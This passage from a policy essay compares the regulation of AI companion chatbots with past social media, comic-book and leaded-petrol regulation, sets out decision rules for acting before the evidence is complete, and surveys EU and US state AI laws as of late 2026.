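However, Antonina Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, warns in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) that laws written in a crisis tend to be blunt, and gives the example of a German law on illegal online speech. The French ban on social media for under-15s supports her point, since the Constitutional Council struck it down partly because it covered almost any platform. Legislators who hurry because time to act is running out are more likely to make this mistake.

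*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two technologies on 21 features and finds that they share 12. For example, both record what users do, learn their preferences and make decisions that outsiders cannot inspect. Appel concludes that the differences are mostly of degree and recommends, among other things, access for researchers and larger safety teams. The history of social media supports the recommendation on access, because European researchers gained a legal route to companies' internal data only in October 2025. But the paper is mainly about moderating content, and a count of shared features is a poor guide to slow harm. The main source of the attachment that worries people is one of the nine differences, namely that a chatbot is itself the user's conversation partner.

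In *Governing AI Companionship*, Wu (2026) expects social media's age limits to carry over to AI companions as far as the technology for enforcing them allows. Wu also expects lawsuits to help against addictive design, but is less sure about legislation. Meta's settlement with the American states suggests that lawsuits can at least change a product. Wu thinks social media rules offer no answer to the social power that AI companions could accumulate, or to the effects on society if a large share of people rely on them.

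### How long each step took

Governments have so far moved much faster on AI companions than they did on social media.

| Step | Social media | Years after launch | AI companions | Years after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Facebook, 2004 | 0 | Character.AI and ChatGPT open to the public, 2022 | 0 |
| Mass use by minors | 73% of online Americans aged 12 to 17 use a social network site, 2010 | 6 | 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 have tried a companion, 2025 | 3 |
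| First serious warning | Twenge and colleagues link teenage depression to screens, 2017 | 13 | Megan Garcia sues over her son's death, 2024 | 2 |
| First binding rule | Britain's Children's Code, 2021 | 17 | New York's companion law, 2025 | 3 |
| First evaluation of a rule | Three-month survey of Australia's minimum age, 2026 | 22 | None known by December 2026 | – |

Several of these dates are matters of judgement. The table leaves out COPPA because it is a privacy law that predates Facebook. Counting from 2017, when the early companion app Replika opened, would add five years to every delay in the last column. Trying a companion once is a much weaker measure of mass use than having a social media account.

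Even so, the first binding rule for social media came 11 years after mass use among teenagers began, whereas the first rule for AI companions came in the same year as mass use. The precedent may have helped, since legislators already had social media bills to copy. But legislators were responding largely to deaths, so the table mainly shows a faster response to acute harm. About a year after mass use of companions began, researchers have no long-term study of how companions affect children, and they still disagree about the effects of social media after 16 years.

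### Where AI is different

AI has spread faster than social media did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to Vykhrest. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the regulator Ofcom showing that two in five British children aged 7 to 12 and four in five teenagers use generative AI. Fast adoption leaves less time to find a comparison group, but it is not a sign of harm. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940, yet few people now think radio damaged a generation.

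The business models differ too, though perhaps by less than it seems. Social media companies mostly sell advertising, so each extra hour of use earns them more. Appel observed in 2024 that the main AI companies leaned towards subscriptions. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and an hour of chat costs the company 10 cents. A girl who chats for 10 hours a month leaves the company with $19, and one who chats for 100 hours leaves it with only $10. But if the first girl cancels after three months and the second stays for two years because she is attached, the company makes $57 from the first and $240 from the second. A subscription therefore still rewards the company for users' attachment, though not for long sessions. Companies with many free users also have a reason to sell advertising.

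In both industries, companies hold most of the data. Outsiders can at least see public posts on social media, whereas chatbot conversations are private from the start. In a 2025 *Science* article summarised by the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias describe a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to academics, who lack the money and data to produce good causal evidence in time. Governments then struggle to justify rules, so the companies have even less reason to pay for research. The cycle fits social media well, and there is no obvious reason it would not also apply to AI.

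One of Appel's differences, that a chatbot normally talks to one person at a time, makes chatbots easier to study than social media. A girl who quits social media while her friends stay on it loses touch with them, which distorts trials of individuals. Giving up a chatbot doesn't cut her off from her friends, so an ordinary randomised trial should capture most of the effect on her. An age limit might also work better for companions than for social media, because a teenager has less reason to keep using a companion just because her friends do. The exception is the problem Wu raises. A teenager whose friends spend their evenings with chatbots may be lonelier whether or not she uses one herself.

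Children are harder to separate from adults on a general assistant than on a social network, because people use the same product for homework, medical questions and complaints about their parents. China's rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026 according to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, partly avoid the problem by covering adults as well. But they apply to "sustained emotional interaction", a term that leaves much to companies' judgement. The country's three leading AI companies removed custom characters first and left their general assistants alone, as Just Security describes, so people can still confide in the assistants.

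The benefits of AI are probably larger and more varied than those of social media, so children would lose more from a broad ban. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 12% of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Banning all teenagers from chatbots to protect that group would also deprive many of the others of a tutor or translator. Bernstein concedes that early rules may restrict benefits nobody knows about yet. She thinks such rules are still worthwhile for AI companions, and her argument is much more convincing for companions than for general assistants.

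AI companies have also been more open about some risks than Meta was. OpenAI worked with MIT on the trial of loneliness and dependence, and published its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Vykhrest praises Anthropic for publishing safety documents and working with outside evaluators, but notes that a leak revealed Meta's rules allowing chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. This openness can end when the results start to hurt the company. Meta also let outside academics publish a large trial of Facebook and Instagram, which began in the same year as Project Mercury. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* reports that many firms joined a US government scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats, but few shared anything useful.

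### The precedent as a warning against alarm

Mansfield, Przybylski and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from social media. They think governments passed laws that the evidence did not support, and fear the same will happen with AI. If the average effect of social media is as small as the best trials suggest, governments may have overreacted over the last decade rather than acted too slowly.

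They also cite rules that seem to have failed. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., and research suggested that the law had no effect. China limits under-18s to three hours of video games a week, and one study found no reduction in heavy play. Meta's 2026 settlement blocks teenagers' access during the same hours as the South Korean law, so its negotiators might have benefited from knowing why that law failed. A curfew may fail because late-night gaming does little damage or because children log in as their parents, so its failure is not evidence that the product was harmless.

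Critics of the argument from small effects reply that researchers may have measured the wrong thing. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues, much as Haidt does, that social media behaves as a complex system and that studies of individual users can miss its wider effects. Its co-authors include Orben, who is often sceptical of claims about harm. But the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges covered whole communities and still found only a small effect.

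Some researchers claim more than their evidence supports. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a review of five years of studies, accepts that poor methods still limit causal claims. It then calls certain features "inherently harmful by design" and a risk to every user, which may be true but is a causal claim.

### Comic books and other false alarms

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a pattern that has repeated for about a century. The public worries about a new technology, and politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the public worries about that instead. In 1941, for example, the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than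 half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared many of them to alcoholics.

The campaign against comic books went further. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comics for juvenile crime. The US Senate held televised hearings that year, and the industry collapsed. Wertham also made a precautionary argument, writing that a good gardener sprays the whole field instead of looking for what is wrong with a single plant.

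Wertham's files became widely available in 2010, and Carol Tilley, a professor of library science, compared them with his book. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry*, she found that Wertham had changed children's ages and words, and had split one 15-year-old's remarks among what seemed to be five boys. He also blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old girl he had never met, leaving out her reading disability and gang membership.

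The evidence against social media is much better than this, because it includes large randomised trials and a natural experiment, and other researchers can check the analysis. The comparison is more damaging to the testimony of parents, teachers and clinicians, which campaigners also use as evidence. *The Case Against Social Media*, from After Babel, lists this testimony as one of seven lines of evidence and cites a survey in which 44% of American parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. In the 1950s, teachers, juvenile court judges and the national parents' association were just as sure that comics harmed children. Parents may notice real harm, but they also see harm where there is none, so their agreement is weak evidence either way.

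Orben also discusses the argument that such panics help politicians avoid harder problems, such as inequality and poor schools. With AI, the neglected problem could be harm to adults. Recent events are partly reassuring, since Australia followed its age limit with a law that also covers adults, and the EU proposed the Digital Fairness Act two months after the KIDS Act. But a rule for children can focus on the wrong danger. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) makes this objection to Britain's plan to keep under-18s off "romantic companion" chatbots, because teenagers mostly confide in ChatGPT and do not treat it as a romantic partner.

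### Leaded petrol and other late warnings

Those who favour early action can point to past failures to act, and leaded petrol is among the worst. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes experts warning of the danger at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925. An alcohol additive worked equally well and experts considered it cleaner, but American companies chose lead, and other countries followed.

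For decades, almost all the research on leaded petrol came from the industry, whose scientists maintained that the lead in people's bodies was normal. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that levels were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. Use of leaded petrol peaked in the mid-1970s, half a century after the warnings. When countries phased it out, the amount of lead in children's blood fell quickly.

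The history of lead resembles that of AI companions in two ways. Companies did most of the early research on lead, and they had a safer design available, much as a chatbot maker can remove guilt-inducing goodbyes and keep the chatbot. The biggest difference is that people had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. Doctors can also measure lead in blood, but they have no such test for emotional dependence.

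Tobacco rules came decades after the proof of harm. Waiting for proof could therefore delay rules for much longer than the research takes, though people who favor waiting tend to assume that rules will follow soon after the proof.

### Choosing examples after the outcome is known

Comics and leaded petrol are both poor guides to how often warnings are right, because people chose them as examples after learning how each case ended. If experts issue 100 warnings about new products and 20 turn out to be correct, the next warning has a one-in-five chance of being right. A legislator could not learn this from a historian of disasters, who would study only the 20 and find that someone always warned in time, or from a historian of panics, who would study only the other 80 and find that the experts were always wrong.

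Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They judged only four to be false alarms: the swine flu epidemic expected in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. The response to the swine flu alarm caused some deaths.

However, the four false alarms among the 88 cases do not give an error rate for precaution, because the other 84 include cases that scientists have not settled and some in which governments never passed a rule. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objected that an earlier version of the study had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The sample also consists of rules that someone had attacked, and none of the four false alarms concerns media or children's leisure.

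Even a reliable error rate would not settle what to do. In the example of 100 warnings, suppose each rule does society one unit of harm, whether or not the warning was right, and ignoring a correct warning does k units. Acting on every warning does 100 units of harm and ignoring them all does 20k, so acting is better if k is more than 5, assuming the rules work perfectly. If they prevent only a fifth of the harm they target, roughly the proportion by which account ownership fell in Australia, acting is better only if k is more than 25. Someone who fears slow harm as much as Haidt does could still reasonably oppose a burdensome rule that most children get around.

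Some of the outcomes are also invisible. If the United States had rejected leaded petrol in 1925, nobody would have seen the damage that decision prevented, and historians might now list the fear of lead among the panics. The benefits lost to a needless rule are just as hard to see.

It is fairer to compare what people knew when each warning was given. In 1925 experts knew that lead was a poison, while in 1954 the case against comics rested largely on one doctor's notes, which nobody else could check. The evidence on social media is somewhere in between. For AI companions, trials show that adults can become attached to them, but there is almost no evidence on the long-term effects on children. The case for early rules therefore depends more on how small a burden they would impose than on any historical parallel.

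## Ways to regulate before the evidence is complete

A government that cannot wait for proof can still compare what a rule would probably prevent with what it would cost. In the simplest version, it acts early if

p × h × e > c

where

- **p** is the probability that the product is harmful;
- **h** is the harm the product does each year if it is harmful;
- **e** is the share of that harm the rule prevents;
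- **c** is the rule's yearly cost, in the same units as h.

Suppose p is 0.3, h is 10 and c is 1. A fully effective rule is worth having, because it prevents 3 units of harm a year on average and costs 1. A rule that prevents only a fifth of the harm isn't, because it prevents 0.6 units on average and still costs 1. The product is equally suspect in both cases, so a government that considers only how dangerous a product might be will sometimes adopt rules that aren't worth having.

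Nobody knows p for a new product. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) considers what regulators should do when they cannot assign probabilities at all, and calls his conclusion a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists. Regulators can partly get around the problem by working out how likely the harm would have to be for a rule to be worthwhile. In the example, the fully effective rule is worthwhile if p is above 10%, and the weak one only if p is above 50%. Officials who disagree about whether p is 20% or 40% can still agree to adopt the first rule and reject the second.

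Estimates of c are often missing too. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had drafted rules for automated decisions and chatbots without estimating what businesses would pay to comply. The complaint is fair, although the Chamber represents those businesses.

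### What the decision rule leaves out

The formula treats each year separately, as if the harm ended when exposure did. That is roughly true of lost sleep, but a pupil who doesn't learn to write an essay at 15 may still be worse off at 30. So h should include harm in later years, and permanent harm is a reason to act on a lower probability.

The formula also adds up a rule's burdens regardless of who bears them. Age checks slightly reduce every adult's privacy, while a ban may deprive a few isolated teenagers of their main source of support. A government could reasonably reject a rule that passes the test if most of the burden falls on people who are already badly off.

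Learning also matters because a government can change its policy when it has new evidence. Suppose a government is planning for ten years, and a two-year study would establish for certain whether the product is harmful. The table gives each policy's expected net benefit, using the same numbers as before.

| Policy | Fully effective rule | Rule that prevents a fifth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 |
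| Act now and learn nothing | 20 | −4 |
| Wait for the study, then act only if the product is harmful | 21.6 | 2.4 |
| Act now, run the study, repeal the rule if the product is harmless | 25.6 | 1.6 |

For example, a government that waits for the study has a 30% chance of finding harm. If it does, a fully effective rule would gain 10 − 1 = 9 units in each of the remaining eight years, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 8 × 9 = 21.6 units.

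Acting early is best for the fully effective rule, but only if the study can continue. If the rule makes the study impossible, for instance by applying to everyone on the same day and leaving no comparison group, waiting is slightly better. For the weak rule, waiting is better whether or not the study can continue. These figures make research look more useful than it is, since few studies give a certain answer in two years. They also assume that legislators repeal rules that turn out to be unnecessary.

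### The argument over evidence in AI policy

Casper and colleagues want regulation to produce evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what companies can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone a process rule, because the less anyone knows about a product, the more there is to gain from making its maker disclose information.

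They list 15 such measures, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU required companies to monitor and report on the effects of their systems after release. They also argue that companies with no duty to document risks have a reason not to, because a court may later see the documents. Meta's internal research suggests that this worry is realistic.

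Casper and colleagues mainly criticize a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They call the article's four proposed milestones too vague for anyone to know when they had been met. They also object that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it.

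The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events, all of which would produce evidence. The report was written for a working group whose principles California's legislators then cited in their main AI safety law. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a ban or a design rule needs.

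Critics of precaution think early rules also do damage. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) objects that the precautionary principle treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". *Law Proofing the Future*, a law journal article from January 2026, rejects the assumption that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Sunstein suspects that supporters of precaution are loss-averse, meaning they notice the losses a new product might cause more than the benefits a rule would take away. That would mean they underestimate c in the formula.

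That is a real danger, because nobody can point to the teenager whom a banned chatbot would have helped. But slow harm has no identifiable victims either, so people may underestimate h too. The criticism is also much stronger against bans than against process rules, which leave the product on sale. Process rules, however, produce evidence only on the topics they cover.

### Measuring people before a product spreads

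A baseline survey records how people are doing before a product reaches them. Researchers recruit a representative sample, measure things such as sleep, mood, friendships and school skills, and then repeat the measurements with the same people every year, in what is called a cohort study.

In 2016, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study began recruiting almost 12,000 American children aged 9 and 10. The National Institutes of Health committed about $290 million in 2020 to fund it for seven more years. That is a lot for one study, but it is less than 2% of the maximum Meta agreed to pay the American states in August 2026.

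Instagram was already six years old when recruitment started, so the study has no baseline for a world without it. The study may have a better baseline for chatbots, since researchers measured these children several times before ChatGPT opened to the public. But most of them are now adults, so a study of how companion chatbots affect 12-year-olds would need a new cohort. Researchers also have to guess in advance which questions will matter. Even with a perfect baseline, they cannot separate the effect of a chatbot from everything else that changed in the same years, unless some people get the chatbot later than others.

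### Staggered introduction

Gambia introduced a vaccine in stages to study a very slow effect. Between 1986 and 1990 it added the hepatitis B vaccine to its childhood programme one vaccination team at a time, in random order. The vaccine should prevent liver cancer, which usually takes decades to develop. Because the order was random, researchers could compare cancer rates many years later between children who got the vaccine and those born before it reached their area.

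Major AI developers have already committed to releasing systems in stages, as Casper and colleagues note, though mainly to catch faults before everyone has the product. A law could require a slower rollout. For example, a company that wanted to give its chatbot a long-term memory might have to offer it to a random half of teenage accounts a year before the rest. Surveys of both halves would then measure how the memory affects teenagers, all of whom would have received it immediately without the law.

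A shorter delay requires more participants. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gradually worsens depression, a year-long trial needed about 1,600 teenagers in each group, while a three-month delay would require about 25,000. A popular chatbot has enough users for either, but persuading 50,000 teenagers to answer a questionnaire would be difficult.

Delaying a chatbot feature by a year for half of the teenagers may deprive them of something good for them. The method fails if those teenagers switch to a rival chatbot that already has the feature, or if the harm takes more than a year to appear.

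Governments can stagger their own rules as well. If Australia had introduced its minimum age for social media in some states a year before the others, researchers would have had a comparison group. Parents in the later states might have objected, and teenagers in the earlier states could have claimed to live in the later ones, but the country would have learned much more about what the rule does.

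### Reports and monitoring after release

Medicines regulators rely heavily on reports from doctors and patients. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide. Anyone who suspects a side effect can now report it, and the regulator looks for drugs and illnesses that are reported together unusually often. If 1% of all reports mention liver damage but 6% of reports about one new drug do, the regulator has a reason to investigate.

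Collecting doctors' reports of suspected side effects is a cheap way to find rare and striking injuries, but it often misses a small increase in a common illness. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 and raised the risk of heart attacks. Many of its users were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug. An early trial raised suspicions, but the manufacturer withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after another randomised trial confirmed the risk. That trial was testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel.

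A reporting scheme for AI companions would probably pick up a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, but would miss one that made millions of users slightly lonelier, because depression and loneliness are already common. Post-market monitoring has to cover ordinary users, not just complaints, to find the second kind of harm. A company could report how many minors talk to its chatbot for more than three hours a day, and pay an independent team to survey a random sample of users each year. The surveys would intrude on users' privacy, and the company would still need a comparison group to establish whether the chatbot caused the harm.

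### Thresholds fixed in advance

Legislators can also decide in advance what result will trigger a rule. If ozone in an American city exceeds the federal limit, the state generally has to plan how to reduce it, without anyone having to prove again that ozone is harmful. For AI companions, a legislature might require stricter design rules if more than 3% of teenage users showed signs of emotional dependence. The legislature would choose the measure and the threshold before anyone knew the result, so neither side could later demand a different standard.

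Chance can set off such a trigger. If the true share is 2.5%, a survey of 500 teenagers would wrongly put it above 3% about one time in five, and a survey of 5,000 about one time in a hundred. An annual survey of 500 would probably trigger the rule within a few years even if the true share stayed the same.

Companies can also change what a law measures without reducing the harm it is meant to prevent. Florida's social media law, for example, covers only services where enough under-16s average at least two hours a day, so a company could avoid the law by keeping more of them to an hour and 50 minutes. The children might benefit from the shorter use, but it would not show that the service was safe.

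Legislators may dislike triggers because they make the law less predictable. When the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI, the Commission proposed starting them once it had confirmed that technical standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. That trigger depended on whether companies had the means to comply, and one that depended on evidence of harm would be even harder to plan for.

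### Expiry and review clauses

An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to argue for it again. A review clause only requires someone to examine how the rule is working.

In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. A 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department judged that any effect on gun violence was likely to be small, and perhaps too small to measure reliably. Congress let the ban expire that September. A rule against slow harm could likewise expire before anyone can measure its effect, for example if the rule lasts ten years and the effect takes fifteen to measure. Legislators can also renew a law out of habit. They should therefore fund the evaluation when they pass the law, and set the law to expire after the results are due.

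Legislators have changed some AI laws without any such clause. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)). Legislators can evidently correct an early rule while few people depend on it, though Colorado's had no results to learn from.

### Proof of safety before sale

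The strictest option is to keep a product off the market until its maker shows it is safe enough. American law does this for e-cigarettes. A company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that selling its product is "appropriate for the protection of public health". The agency weighs smokers who might switch to the product against non-smokers, including teenagers, who might take up nicotine. This standard suits slow harm well because it covers the whole population.

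In practice, companies applied to sell more than six million products by a deadline in September 2020, counting each flavour and strength separately. By 2025 the FDA had authorised a few dozen. Shops continued to sell many of the others illegally, and teenagers continued to use them. The rule probably kept some harmful products away from children, but it also held back products that might have helped adults stop smoking.

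Long trials would also delay chatbots, and short ones would miss harms that appear slowly, as the trials that led to Vioxx's approval did. Requiring proof of safety before sale therefore makes the most sense for products with small benefits and a serious risk of permanent harm. A companion chatbot that acts as a 12-year-old's boyfriend might qualify, but a general assistant would not.

A bill in Hawaii would have applied the idea to AI in general by requiring innovators to show that their technology "does not cause harm". Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* calls this a sure way to kill a new technology. The criticism is justified if legislators take the wording literally, since no company could meet that standard. The EU KIDS Act proposal would require much less, mainly that companies follow design rules.

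### What AI laws cover by late 2026

Existing AI laws contain parts of several of these instruments, but few of their provisions concern slow effects.

| Instrument | Nearest example in the EU AI Act or US state AI law | Use against slow effects |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline survey or cohort | None known | None |
| Staggered introduction | EU rules for supervised real-world tests before sale | Little, because the tests are temporary and need no comparison group |
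| Reporting and monitoring | EU monitoring of high-risk systems; California's incident reports; Connecticut's layoff notices | Mainly the layoff notices |
| Threshold fixed in advance | Limits on the computing power used to train a model | Little, because they measure the model's size and not its effects |
| Expiry or review | Yearly reviews of key definitions in California and of the lists of banned and high-risk uses in the EU | Possible, if reviewers look for them |
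| Proof before sale | EU checks on high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Little, because companies need not measure long-term effects |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that marks exams or ranks job applicants, to collect data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, the monitoring and incident reporting duties began to apply to AI in certain regulated products on 2 August 2026. But the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as exams and hiring, and to August 2028 for regulated products. The duties therefore probably have little practical effect yet.

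The amendments also replaced a binding template for monitoring plans with guidance, due by September 2027. Most systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Even a company that complies may miss a slow effect. For example, a maker of exam-marking software would check whether the software marks fairly and accurately, but would not check whether pupils write worse after five years of writing for a machine.

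Two other provisions of the AI Act are broader, and a regulator could use them against slow harms. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, and according to its preamble such harm may accumulate over time. The Act also requires makers of the most powerful general models to assess "systemic risks", which can include damage to society as a whole. A regulator would need evidence that a harm was likely before using either provision, and neither requires anyone to run a long-term study.

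The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which regulates the most powerful AI models, mainly covers sudden events. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, through "a single incident". That definition would have excluded leaded petrol. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. This makes the reports less useful as an early warning.

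New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shares some key definitions with California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It also focuses on catastrophic harm (Fisher Phillips, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits (NewsTalk 600 KCOL, *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026)). California has gone further on verification and will certify independent organisations to check companies' safety claims (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026)). Outside auditors could in principle examine effects that appear slowly, but only if someone asked them to.

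The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) does more about slow effects. From January 2027, companies must take measures to stop AI companions from isolating minors from family and friends, praising them excessively or acting hurt when they want to leave. The law explicitly mentions "inappropriate emotional dependence". It applies if a company has reason to believe that a user is under 18, so companies cannot avoid it simply by not confirming users' ages. The companion provisions set design rules but do not require companies to measure whether children become less dependent.

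Another part of the Connecticut law does gather evidence. According to the National Law Review, employers that announce a mass layoff have had to tell the state since 1 October 2026 whether it is related to their use of AI or another technological change. Over several years, these notices could reveal a trend that no single layoff would. But they will miss much of AI's effect on jobs, because firms don't have to file one when they stop hiring junior staff, and employers judge for themselves whether AI was involved in a layoff.

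Congress may yet override some of these state laws. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would do so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Companies would find a single national standard easier to follow than 50 different ones, but differences between states give researchers comparison groups. If Connecticut's companion rules survive, researchers could compare its teenagers with those in states that still allow chatbots to urge children not to log off.
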